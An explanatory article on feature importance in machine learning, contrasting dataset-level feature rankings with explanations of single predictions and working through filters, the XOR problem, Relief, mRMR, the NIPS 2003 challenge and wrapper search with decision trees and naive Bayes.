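# Ranking features over a whole dataset versus explaining single predictions

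## Two ways to say which features matter

A machine learning model makes predictions from measured inputs called features, such as the activity of a gene, the temperature on a given day, or the number of times a word occurs in an e-mail. Researchers can find out which features a model depends on in two ways. They can rank the features by how useful each one is on average over a whole dataset, or they can work out which features drove a single prediction. The two methods can give different answers even when both are correct.

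*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives a small constructed example of this. Points lie on a flat surface, some inside a right-angled triangle and some outside it. A model has to tell the inside points from the outside ones using two features, their horizontal and vertical positions. Over the whole dataset, the two features are equally important, as the paper acknowledges.

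Which features matter for a single point depends on where it lies in the triangle. Suppose the right angle is at (0, 0) and the other two corners are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A point at (0.02, 0.40) lies just inside the vertical edge. Moving it 0.03 to the left takes it out of the triangle, but moving it 0.03 up or down does not, so only the horizontal feature matters there. Along the bottom edge, only the vertical feature matters. A point at (0.49, 0.49) lies just inside the hypotenuse, and a step of 0.03 to the right or upwards takes it out, so both features matter, as they do at the corners. Swapping the axes leaves this triangle unchanged, so any fair average must rank the two features equally, even though they are not equally important for points near the two shorter edges and away from the corners.

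Baehrens and colleagues used the triangle to argue against feature selection, the older practice of choosing a useful subset of the features. They granted that it gives "a coarse impression about the global usefulness of each input dimension", but objected that this "ensemble view" gives no answer for a single instance. They criticized input pruning in neural networks (deleting inputs a network doesn't need) for the same reason. The only classifiers they exempted were decision trees, where anyone can read off the sequence of tests that led to a given prediction. They proposed computing the gradient of the model's predicted probability at the instance being explained.

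In machine learning, "ensemble" usually means a group of models that vote, such as the trees of a random forest, and *Feature Selection Tutorial with Python Examples* (2021) uses it that way. Here, "training ensemble" means the whole collection of training examples. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in this sense when it describes feature selection as finding the features that are salient for the whole ensemble of training data.

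### Learning from examples

The triangle is a problem in supervised learning. A learner uses training examples with known features and targets to build a model that predicts the target for new examples. The task is called classification if the target is a class and regression if it is a number.

*Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a table small enough to check by hand. It records whether a user of a discussion website read or skipped each of eighteen articles, along with four features: whether the user knew the author, whether the article started a new thread or followed up an old one, whether it was long or short, and whether the user was at home or at work. The task is to predict the user's action for two more articles, for which the table gives only the features.

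Length is the best single predictor of what the user reads. The user skipped all seven long articles and read nine of the eleven short ones, so guessing from length alone is right for sixteen of the eighteen articles. Guessing from the thread is right for thirteen. Guessing from the author or the place of reading is right for nine, which is no better than chance. But the two short articles the user skipped were the only short follow-ups by unknown authors, so length, thread and author together account for every row. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The author matters for some articles even though it is no use as a predictor on its own.

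A rule that fits eighteen examples perfectly may reflect the user's habits or an accident of those eighteen rows. To find out, practitioners hold some examples back from training and measure the error on those. The same textbook's section on *Overfitting* distinguishes a validation set, which helps to choose between models and is therefore part of the learning, from a test set, which serves only to judge the finished model. It says, "It is cheating to use the test set as part of learning." The rule also applies to choosing features, because picking them by looking at all the data lets the test examples influence the model.

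Holding examples back for validation leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when there are few to begin with. Cross-validation reduces this problem by using every example for both training and validation, in different rounds. The practitioner splits the training examples at random into k groups of about equal size, then trains k times, each time leaving out a different group and measuring the error on it. With k = 10, each round trains on 90% of the examples and validates on the other 10%. When each group holds only one example, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, warn that leave-one-out estimates have high variance and tend to be too optimistic, particularly when the examples were not drawn properly independently.

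Models also differ in the shapes they can fit. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the features,

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and for classification it compares the sum with a threshold. With two features, that means drawing a straight line and putting one class on each side. A nonlinear model can draw curves, corners and closed shapes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that in a linear model, each feature has the same importance for every data point. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by w₁, whatever the starting value. The product w₁x₁ does vary between examples, so a single prediction can still need explaining, but one list of weights covers all of them. In a nonlinear model, the important features can change from point to point. They illustrate this with a classic dataset of iris flowers, where the task is to tell one species from two others by sepal width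 and length. Their linear model used sepal width for every flower, while their nonlinear model used different combinations of width and length for different flowers.

### Selecting features and explaining predictions

Guyon and Elisseeff sort the methods of feature selection into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter scores features from the data alone, before anyone trains a predictive model. For example, a filter could count how many of the eighteen articles each feature sorts correctly by itself. This filter would discard both the author feature and the place-of-reading feature.

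A wrapper trains a given model on many subsets of the features and keeps the subset that predicts best. On the reading table, it can find that length, thread and author together sort all eighteen articles, while no pair of features sorts more than sixteen.

An embedded method selects features as part of training the model, for instance through a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It does not need to train a new model from scratch for every subset of features or set aside part of the training data for validation.

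A dataset-level ranking orders the features by their usefulness averaged over all examples. Much of the literature calls this a global explanation. A per-example explanation, or local explanation, identifies the features that drove the prediction for one example. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) makes the same distinction between local methods, which explain individual predictions, and global methods, which describe how the model behaves on average for a given dataset.

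One of the two undecided articles in the reading table shows that the top-ranked feature may not explain a single prediction. The article is a short follow-up by an unknown author. Length ranks highest, and length alone predicts that the user will read the article. But the rule that fits all eighteen rows predicts that the user will skip it, because the author is unknown and the article is a follow-up. Length can't explain that prediction, since it is the only one of the three features that favors reading.

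Averaging can also produce a summary that fits no single example. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a neural network recognised some ships in photographs by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average over all the ship images highlighted the centre of the picture, presumably because photographers tend to put ships there. That average is little help in finding out which features the network uses.

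*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods for engineering models, observes that explanations of single predictions from most local methods can be averaged to give a global picture. It also describes practitioners who form a global picture before "zooming in" on single cases. They need separate explanations for those cases, because the individual values cannot be recovered from an average.

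But per-example methods have troubles of their own. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, take a model that switches between two formulas. When feature x₆ is negative, the prediction is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. When x₆ is positive, it is a₃x₃ + a₄x₄. For an example with negative x₆, the features x₃ and x₄ play no part in the prediction. One of the most popular per-example measures, the SHAP value, can credit them anyway. A SHAP value is one feature's share of a single prediction, and computing it means averaging the feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. Some of those subsets leave out x₆. The calculation then lets x₆ vary, and so brings in the formula that the model did not use. With independent features, the credit that x₃ receives works out as

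K · a₃ · (x₃ − the average of x₃),

where K is proportional to the probability that x₆ is positive. The more often other examples use the second formula, the more credit x₃ gets on an example that does not use it.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. The SHAP value compares a prediction with what the model would predict on average if some of the features were unknown, and the second formula is relevant to that comparison. But the credit is wrong as an account of what the model did with this example. Amoukou and Brunel add that dataset-level measures mostly rest on firmer statistical theory, with known guarantees about how the estimates behave as data accumulate. Their own method works at a level between the whole dataset and the single example. It measures how much worse each example's prediction gets without a given feature, groups examples with similar patterns,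 and reports the average within each group.

### What a ranking is for

Guyon and Elisseeff give three reasons for ranking features: to improve predictions, to make predictors faster and cheaper, and to better understand the process that generated the data. As of 1997, few fields worked with more than 40 features. By 2003, a study of gene activity could start with 6,000 to 60,000, usually measured on fewer than 100 patients, so researchers needed a way to shorten the list.

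The three aims can call for different sets of features. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case in which two features measure the same thing with independent noise. Each feature averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses only one feature misclassifies at least about 16% of examples. Averaging the two reduces the noise by a factor of √2, and the error falls to about 8%. Keeping both is better for accuracy, but if every measurement costs money, it might be reasonable to keep one and accept the extra errors.

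Suppose instead that the two features are perfect copies of each other, say two genes whose activity always rises and falls together. The second adds nothing to the prediction, so dropping it reduces cost without reducing accuracy. But a biologist who wants to understand the disease needs to see both, because the data can't show which of them, if either, is involved. Guyon and Elisseeff note more generally that picking the most relevant features is usually not the best way to build a predictor, and that a set that predicts well may leave out many relevant features because they are redundant. A gene's absence from the selected set is therefore only weak evidence that it is unrelated to the disease.

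Any dataset-level ranking therefore raises the questions of what the averaging hid and whether the ranking describes the model or the world the data came from.

The triangle and the reading table partly answer the question about averaging. The question about the world is harder, and explaining single predictions does not settle it. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretability, lays out the steps. The world yields data, a learner fits a model to the data, and an explanation describes the model. If either of the first two steps goes wrong, the explanation will be faithful to a mistaken model. Baehrens and colleagues show this on their own triangle. They fitted a linear version of their model to the points, although no straight line can separate the inside of a triangle from the outside. The model missed the true boundary, and the explanations for single points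 reproduced the error. The researchers write that such explanations describe the model, "which in turn may or may not capture the true situation".

A feature can be important to an accurate model without causing the outcome. Molnar and colleagues give the example of predicting tomorrow's weather when the only available feature is whether the ground is wet. Wet ground would rank high because it carries information about today's weather, which affects tomorrow's, but it doesn't cause tomorrow's weather itself. Guyon and Elisseeff raise the same difficulty for genes, where observational data show which activity levels go together with which symptoms, but it takes "a leap of faith" to decide which gene set off the other. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. A model audit aims to learn about the model, so an auditor is finished after reporting that the weather model relies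 on wet ground. Scientific inference uses the model to learn about the phenomenon, so a meteorologist would still have to work out why the ground was wet.

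## The XOR problem: what scoring features one at a time misses

Filters rank features without using a model, so they are the simplest way to see what a dataset-level ranking can miss. In the basic version that Guyon and Elisseeff describe, the researcher scores each feature with a formula that uses only that feature and the target, then sorts the features by score. The common formulas detect different kinds of relationship, but all miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

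### Correlation, Fisher's criterion and mutual information

The Pearson correlation between a feature xᵢ and the target y is

R(i) = cov(xᵢ, y) / √(var(xᵢ) · var(y)).

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the feature and the target tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The denominator keeps R(i) between −1 and 1. R(i)² is the fraction of the target's variance that a straight-line fit to this one feature explains, so ranking features by R(i)² ranks them by how well a line fits. The formula also works for two classes if the researcher codes them as −1 and +1.

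Fisher's criterion applies to classes directly. It divides the variance between the classes by the variance within them. Chen and Lin, in *Combining SVMs with Various Feature Selection Strategies*, used this version:

F(i) = [(m₊ − m)² + (m₋ − m)²] / (s₊² + s₋²).

Here m is the feature's average over all examples, m₊ and m₋ are its averages in the two classes, and s₊² and s₋² are its variances within them. A feature that averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, has F = 1 and R² = 0.5. When the classes are the same size, a feature with a higher F also has a higher R², so both scores rank the features in the same order.

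Both scores depend on differences between class averages, but a feature can determine the class even when those averages are equal. Suppose a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the target is 1 when the feature is 0 and 0 otherwise. The feature averages 0 in both classes, so its correlation and its Fisher score are both 0. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest transforming features first, for example by squaring them or taking logarithms. Squaring this feature separates the classes perfectly, but the researcher has to think of trying it.

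Mutual information doesn't require a guess about the shape of the relationship. For features and targets with a limited number of values, it is

I(i) = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x, y) · log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ].

This measures, in bits, how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the target. It is 0 only if the two are independent. In the example with −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.92 bits, all of the uncertainty about the target. But the researcher has to estimate the probabilities. Counting is enough for a feature with four values and a target with three classes, because there are only 12 joint frequencies to estimate. Continuous features need binning or smoothing, and Guyon and Elisseeff point out that assuming normal distributions gives a criterion similar to a correlation again.

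Scoring features one at a time, as a filter does, takes little computation. With 500 features, a filter computes and sorts 500 scores, while an exhaustive search would have to consider more than 10¹⁵⁰ subsets. A filter is also less prone to overfitting, because a search that tries huge numbers of subsets is likely to find one that fits the training examples by accident. Guyon and Elisseeff describe using a filter as accepting some bias in exchange for what may be much less variance. They add that the number of examples a ranking needs may grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, which would make filters attractive for gene data.

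### XOR in numbers

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Let x₁ and x₂ be the results of two independent fair coin flips, and let the target be y = x₁ XOR x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

When x₁ = 0, the two values of y are equally likely, and the same is true when x₁ = 1. The feature averages 1/2 in both classes, so its correlation with y and its Fisher score are 0. Each combination of x₁ and y has probability 1/4, which equals P(x₁) · P(y) = 1/2 · 1/2. Every logarithm in the mutual information is therefore log₂ 1 = 0, so x₁ provides 0 bits of information about y. The same results hold for x₂ by symmetry.

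Together, x₁ and x₂ determine y completely. Each of the four rows has probability 1/4, while P(x₁, x₂) · P(y) = 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio of the first to the second is 2 in every row, so the pair provides 4 · 1/4 · log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information about y, the maximum for a fair binary target.

A one-at-a-time filter will therefore score both features as useless. In a real sample, their scores would differ slightly from 0 by chance, but so would the scores of features that have nothing to do with the target. Among thousands of features, some of these irrelevant ones would rank higher than x₁ and x₂.

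Scoring every pair of features would solve this problem but would miss interactions among three. If the target is 1 when an odd number of three coin flips come up 1, then each flip and each pair carries 0 bits about the target, while all three together carry 1 bit. The same construction works for any number of features.

### Equal scores, unequal pairs

XOR is an extreme case, but one-at-a-time scores can also mislead about features that do well alone. The independent copies and perfect copies described earlier have the same class averages (−1 and +1) and the same standard deviation (1). They differ only in how the two features vary together within a class. If their correlation within each class is ρ, the average of the two has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2), and the lowest possible error from using both is

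Φ(−√(2/(1 + ρ))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Correlation within each class | Error with one feature | Error with both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect copies) | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0 (independent copies) | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| −0.5 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| −0.9 | 15.9% | 0.0004% |

Anticorrelated features complement each other because noise that pushes one up tends to push the other down, so most of it cancels when the model adds them. Guyon and Elisseeff conclude that two features can complement each other even when they are very highly correlated or anticorrelated. Every feature in the table has the same R², Fisher score and mutual information with the target, so no one-at-a-time filter can distinguish a second feature that adds nothing from one that almost eliminates the error. Guyon and Elisseeff also construct a feature that is useless alone but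 improves prediction when added to a good one.

### Relief: averaging local comparisons

Kenji Kira and Larry Rendell published a filter in 1992, called Relief, that can detect XOR without searching through pairs. Urbanowicz, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Relief-Based Feature Selection*, give the procedure for two classes:

1. Set every feature's weight W to 0.
2. Pick a training example at random.
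3. Find its nearest hit, which is the most similar example of the same class, and its nearest miss, which is the most similar example of the other class.
4. For each feature, subtract its difference from the nearest hit and add its difference from the nearest miss, both divided by m.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until m examples have had their turn.

The update in step 4 is

W ← W − diff(example, hit)/m + diff(example, miss)/m.

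For a categorical feature, diff is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical feature, diff is the absolute difference between the values divided by the feature's range. The sum of diff over all features is the distance used to find the nearest examples. Final weights lie between −1 and 1.

Urbanowicz and colleagues work through a table with all eight combinations of three binary features, where y = x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ is irrelevant. The example (1, 0, 1) belongs to class 1. Its nearest hit is (1, 0, 0), which differs only in x₃, so x₃ loses a point. The misses (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) tie for nearest. The first differs only in x₁ and the second only in x₂, so each of those features gains half a point. The other seven examples give the same result. The totals are 4 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and −8 for x₃, or 0.5, 0.5 and −1 after dividing by m = 8. x₃ scores so low because the table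 has no repeated rows. In a large sample, the nearest hit would usually be an identical example, and x₃ would score about 0.

Relief works because it compares only neighbours. Two neighbouring examples of different classes mostly agree on the other features, so a feature that differs between them is a good candidate for what changed the class. If Relief instead compared each example in the same table with all the others, x₁ would differ from 2/3 of the other examples in its class and from 1/2 of those in the other class, giving it a weight of 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. x₂ and x₃ would get the same weight, so the weights would no longer distinguish the features. Urbanowicz and colleagues report a general proof that Relief loses the ability to detect interactions as the number of neighbours approaches the size of the dataset.

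So a dataset-level score can reflect interactions if it averages local comparisons, but it is still an average. Urbanowicz and colleagues describe another target, which is 1 when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. With many examples, Relief's weights approach 0.75 for x₁ and about 0.19 for each of the others. Each weight averages the credit a feature gets for the changes that would flip an example's class. But for the example (1, 0, 0), changing x₁ leaves the class at 0, while changing either x₂ or x₃ makes it 1. The weights don't show that x₁, the top-ranked feature, gets no credit for this example.

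Relief's weights also don't show which features interact, or whether a high weight comes from an interaction. Irrelevant features count towards the distance too, so with enough of them, the "nearest" examples are close to random. A popular successor, ReliefF, reduces the effect of noise by averaging over several nearest hits and misses, usually ten of each.

### Removing redundant features

A perfect copy of a good feature gets the same Relief weight as the original, so the top of the ranking can fill up with copies. Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection, or mRMR, penalizes this redundancy. *Feature selection based on mutual information* (Peng, Long and Ding, 2005) starts from the ideal of choosing the set of features that jointly has the strongest statistical dependency on the target. This is hard to do directly because even ten features with three values each have 59,049 combinations,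 and few datasets have enough examples to estimate the probability of each.

mRMR uses only quantities that involve two variables at a time. It begins with the feature that has the most mutual information with the target. Then, given the set S of features chosen so far, it adds the feature xⱼ with the highest value of

I(xⱼ; y) − (1/|S|) · Σ I(xⱼ; xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the features xᵢ in S. The term on the left is the feature's relevance, and the subtracted term is its average redundancy with the features already chosen. If S contains only one feature, a perfect copy of it can't score above 0, because no feature has more information about the target than about itself.

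*MINERVA* (2025) notes that many filters based on mutual information use this method because searching for the best subset of features is computationally intractable. *Optimal Data Reduction under Information-Theoretic Criteria* (2025) lists studies in which the method did well on real data, including lung cancer and heart arrhythmia datasets.

But mRMR doesn't solve the XOR problem. Both XOR features have a relevance of 0 and no redundancy with each other, so it can't distinguish them from noise. The formula compares features with each other and with the target, but it doesn't measure how much information two features jointly provide about the target.

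mRMR can also reject a feature that would be useful alongside one it has already chosen. Suppose that two features each average −0.3 in one class and +0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.9 within each class. A classifier using one feature misclassifies 38% of examples, while a classifier using both misclassifies 9%. But once mRMR has chosen one of them, the other has a relevance of less than 0.1 bits and a redundancy of more than 0.5 bits, so it scores below a feature of pure noise, which scores 0.

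### Madelon and the 2003 challenge

In 2003, the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a feature selection competition. According to Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, 78 research groups took part over 13 weeks. Four of the five datasets came from real problems: detecting cancer, sorting texts, finding drugs and recognising handwritten digits. The organisers mixed in decoy features, which resembled the real ones but carried no information about the class. The fifth dataset, Madelon, was artificial, and the organisers intended it as a case where no feature is informative by itself.

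Guyon (2003), in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, describes how she built Madelon. Five useful features define a five-dimensional cube with 32 corners. Points cluster around each corner, and each class gets 16 clusters. The program that generated Madelon produces XOR when it is set to use two useful features and two clusters per class on opposite corners. Madelon also has five features that are random linear mixtures of the useful ones, and ten that repeat useful or mixed features. The remaining 480 of its 500 features are decoys. Guyon also flipped 1% of the labels. Entrants had 2,000 labelled training examples and had to predict the classes of 1,800 test examples.

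Before the competition, Guyon tried a simple linear method on Madelon and got 41% error, not much better than guessing. Classifying each example by its three nearest neighbours, using only the five useful features, gave 10% error. So most of the difficulty was in finding the right features and fitting a nonlinear model to them.

The results below come from Guyon's trial, Chen and Lin's paper, and *Results of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues.

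| Method on Madelon | Features used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, no selection | 500 | 40.2% (validation) |
| Fisher-type filter, then support vector machine | 13 | 13.0% (validation) |
| Three nearest neighbours, given the useful features | 5 | 10% (Guyon's trial) |
| Bayesian support vector machine (Madelon winner) | 8 | 7.2% (test) |
| Chen and Lin's entry of 1 December | 24 | 6.6% (test) |
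| Neal and Zhang's entry of 8 December | 500 | 6.2% (test) |

A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Chen and Lin used a version that can draw curved boundaries but measures the similarity of two examples by their distance over all features. Because 480 of the 500 features are decoys, that distance is mostly noise. Other entries made slightly fewer errors than the one with eight features, but the organisers treated statistically indistinguishable error rates as ties and favoured the smaller set of features, so the eight-feature entry won.

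A Fisher-type filter would find nothing on a true XOR problem, yet on Madelon the 13 features it kept cut the error from 40% to 13%. This is probably because Madelon assigns its corners to classes at random. If 10 of the 16 corners on one side of the cube happen to belong to the same class, the corresponding feature has a weak signal of its own. The linear mixtures could pick up some signal too. So Chen and Lin's success with this filter isn't evidence that scoring features one at a time can detect interactions.

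Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won the competition overall. They cut the inputs to at most a few hundred, either with one-at-a-time significance tests or by combining features into fewer new ones. They then trained Bayesian models, including neural networks, that learned how much weight to give each input. Several other leading groups also combined filters with embedded methods, and some used only filters. Guyon and colleagues found that even plain Pearson correlation was very effective, though it left in many redundant features. Some of the best entries did no selection, but in every case another entry came close with a small fraction of the features.

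This is good evidence that simple filters are useful for prediction, but weaker evidence that interactions are rare in real data, because the organisers had used similar scores to prepare some of the datasets. For the drug dataset, Guyon ranked 139,351 features with a one-at-a-time score, kept the top 100,000, and scrambled the lower half of those to make decoys. This could have dropped or scrambled any feature that mattered only in combination with others. Guyon acknowledged that the design favoured the one-at-a-time score.

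### Newer tests

Researchers have proposed dozens of filters since then, and their published results are hard to compare. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 studies from 1994 to 2025. On average, the new methods beat every rival they were compared with on 78% of the datasets. That figure was 100% for studies before 2010, which used 3.4 datasets on average, and 68.5% for studies from the 2020s, which used 11. Ebiele and colleagues used each study's most favourable configuration, so the percentages summarise what researchers reported, not how good the filters are.

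Simulated data allow a more direct test, because the researchers know which features matter. Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, ran 12 versions of Relief on 2,310 simulated datasets, most of them modelled on genetics. They also tested one-at-a-time mutual information and a random ordering. For pairs of features that matter only through their interaction, the average ranks on a scale from 1 (best) to 100 were:

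| Method | Average rank of the interacting features |
|---|---|
| Best Relief version | 9.9 |
| ReliefF with 10 neighbours | 16.1 |
| Mutual information | 49.6 |
| Random order | 51.2 |

Mutual information did about as badly as chance, as the XOR calculation predicts. On three-way XOR with 100 features and 1,600 examples, ReliefF ranked the right features at or near the top, but several versions of Relief that compare each example with many others failed. No version could reliably find four-way or five-way XOR. With 100,000 features, no version could consistently keep both members of an interacting pair out of the bottom quarter of the ranking.

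The versions that did best on interacting pairs also score distant examples, with the signs reversed. This made them worse at finding features that matter on their own. With 10,000 or more features, they were no better than a random ordering at finding a single such feature, while mutual information always ranked it first, even among 100,000. The team designed five of the 12 versions. On datasets with either kind of effect, the best of these five had an average rank of 6.75, against 6.78 for an older version called MultiSURF, so the new designs added little there.

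A researcher usually doesn't know in advance which kind of effect a dataset contains. Urbanowicz and colleagues suggest running a Relief-type filter and a filter that scores features one at a time on the same data, then combining the top features from both.

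## Decision trees and naive Bayes: choosing features by retraining the model

A wrapper, unlike a filter, retrains the model on each subset of features it tries. It can therefore find features that help only in combination and show when a feature makes a particular model worse.

An artificial dataset called Monk1 shows how irrelevant features can make a decision tree less accurate. It describes robots by their head shape, body shape and jacket colour, what they are holding, whether they are smiling and whether they wear a tie. A robot belongs to the target class if its head and body have the same shape or if its jacket is red, so the other three features are irrelevant. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, trained a decision tree on 124 robots and tested it on all 432 possible ones. The tree misclassified 24.3% of them when it was trained with all six features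 and 11.1% when it was trained with only the three relevant ones.

C4.5, the program that built the tree, starts with the feature that best separates the classes, splits the examples by its value, and repeats this within each group. After a few splits the groups are small, and an irrelevant feature can separate a handful of robots by chance. Five of the 15 tests in the first tree used irrelevant features. Extra features can make a real learner less accurate because it has a limited number of examples, though they could never reduce the accuracy of an ideal classifier that had the true probability of every class.

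### Searching through subsets

Kohavi and John treat the learner as a black box. Each possible subset of features is a state in a search, and the simplest version of the search works like this:

1. Start with no features (forward selection) or with all of them (backward elimination).
2. Score the current subset by training the learner on those features alone and estimating its accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. Repeat the cross-validation, up to five times, while the standard deviation of the estimate is above 1%. Subtract 0.1 percentage points per feature, so that the smaller of two equally accurate subsets wins.
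3. Score every subset that differs from the current one by a single added or deleted feature.
4. Move to the best of these if it beats the current subset, and go back to step 3. Otherwise stop.
5. Train the learner on the chosen features and measure its accuracy on test examples that played no part in the search.

This is a greedy search, also called hill-climbing, and it can stop too early. On Monk1, forward selection begins with jacket colour, which alone classifies 75% of the robots correctly. Adding just head shape or just body shape doesn't help, because a robot with a round head, for example, is no more likely than any other to have a matching body. When Kohavi and John ran this search with ID3, a version of the tree program that doesn't prune its trees, the search stopped at one feature with 25% error.

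Best-first search can get past this point. It keeps every subset scored so far and expands the highest-scoring one it hasn't yet expanded, even if that subset scores below the current best. Kohavi and John stopped it after five expansions in a row without an improvement of more than 0.1 percentage points. On Monk1 it found all three relevant features, and ID3's error fell from 17.6% with all six features to 2.8%.

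Backward elimination starts with the interacting features already together, which helps when many features interact. In another artificial dataset, the class is 1 when at least three of seven features are 1, and three more features are irrelevant. Forward best-first search with ID3 stopped without choosing any features. The backward search found the seven relevant features, and the tree made no errors.

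None of these searches is sure to find the best subset. A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one. That is 64 subsets for the six features of Monk1, 1,024 for ten features, and about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ for the 180 features in Kohavi and John's largest dataset. Guyon and Elisseeff note that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of features.

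Exact answers are still possible for small problems. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) starts from 17 features of browser behaviour and enumerates all 9,401 subsets of one to five features. *Complete Search for Feature Selection in Decision Trees* (Ruggieri, 2019) skips subsets that cannot lead to a better tree, and finds the best-scoring subset in reasonable time for small datasets with up to about 60 features.

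Even a partial search takes a lot of computing time. Kohavi and John sped up theirs by combining the most promising single changes into one step, such as deleting several features at once. On the 180-feature dataset, this backward search scored 3,555 subsets. Removing one feature at a time would have meant scoring at least 30,240. The faster search still took about 46 hours on a 1990s workstation, compared with a minute and a half to run C4.5 once.

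### Strong relevance, weak relevance and irrelevance

It might seem that the best subset must be the set of relevant features. To check this, Kohavi and John needed a definition of relevance that doesn't depend on the learner. Let Sᵢ stand for all the features except Xᵢ. The feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur together,

P(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ P(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

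In other words, Xᵢ can still change the probability of a class when all the other features are already known. Xᵢ is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but there is some smaller set S′ᵢ of the other features for which

P(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ) ≠ P(Y = y | S′ᵢ = s′ᵢ).

A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant.

The correlated XOR example has five binary features. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent fair coin flips, X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. The target is Y = X₁ XOR X₂.

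- X₁ is strongly relevant. Suppose X₂ = 0, so that X₄ = 1. Without X₁, the probability that Y = 1 is 1/2, whatever X₃ and X₅ are. If X₁ = 1, it rises to 1.
- X₂ is weakly relevant. It adds nothing when X₁ and X₄ are known, because X₄ gives away its value. But if only X₁ = 0 is known, the probability that Y = 1 is 1/2, and learning that X₂ = 1 raises it to 1. The same argument applies to X₄, with the roles of X₂ and X₄ exchanged.
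- X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant, because they say nothing about X₁, X₂ or X₄, and so nothing about Y, whichever other features are known.

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, introduced the two degrees of relevance because older definitions gave odd results for this example. If a relevant feature must change the class probabilities by itself, all five features are irrelevant, as in plain XOR. If it must add information beyond all the others combined, only X₁ is relevant, although predicting Y requires X₂ or X₄. Under a third definition, all five are relevant, including X₃ and X₅.

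Exact opposites are rare in real data, but common ways of coding data have the same effect. If a researcher turns a colour with four possible values into four yes-or-no features, any one of them follows from the other three, so none is strongly relevant, even if colour determines the class. For the same reason, two genes that always rise and fall together can't be strongly relevant, and a wrapper that penalises extra features will tend to keep only one of them.

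### Relevant is not the same as useful

Even strongly relevant features can be missing from the best subset. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be independent fair coin flips, and let the target be (X₁ AND X₂) OR X₃. All three features are strongly relevant. Suppose the learner can only produce conjunctions, which are rules that join conditions with AND. The rule "X₃ = 1" is wrong for only one of the eight combinations, (1, 1, 0), so its accuracy is 87.5%. The rule "X₁ = 1 AND X₃ = 1" also gets (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) wrong, so its accuracy is 62.5%. No other conjunction is as accurate as "X₃ = 1", so the best subset for this learner leaves out two strongly relevant features.

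An irrelevant feature can also be necessary. Kohavi and John describe a simple linear classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the class from whether the sum is above 0. Suppose it must identify people taller than 180 cm using only their height. Heights are always positive, so any weight gives the same prediction for everybody. Now add a feature that always equals 1. It is irrelevant by every definition, since a constant carries no information. But with a weight of 1 on height and −180 on the constant, the classifier is always right. Kohavi and John think such cases are rare in practice and that irrelevant features should generally be removed.

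Their most surprising example uses naive Bayes. For each class, this learner multiplies the overall frequency of the class by the probability of each feature value within that class, then predicts the class with the largest product. It treats the features as independent within each class, which is often false. In the example, the target is 1 when at least three of seven binary features are 1, and naive Bayes is trained on all 128 combinations with the correct labels. For any combination with exactly two 1s, the product is 0.0035 for class 1 and 0.0033 for class 0. Naive Bayes therefore wrongly predicts class 1 for all 21 such combinations, and its accuracy is 83.6%.

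Hiding any one of the seven features raises the accuracy to 88.3%. In six of the 21 combinations, the hidden feature was one of the two 1s, so naive Bayes now receives a single 1 and correctly predicts class 0. It makes no new mistakes. A filter that scores these features separately has to give all seven the same score, because the target depends on each in the same way. It therefore has no basis for dropping just one. A wrapper can find the improvement by testing naive Bayes with one feature hidden.

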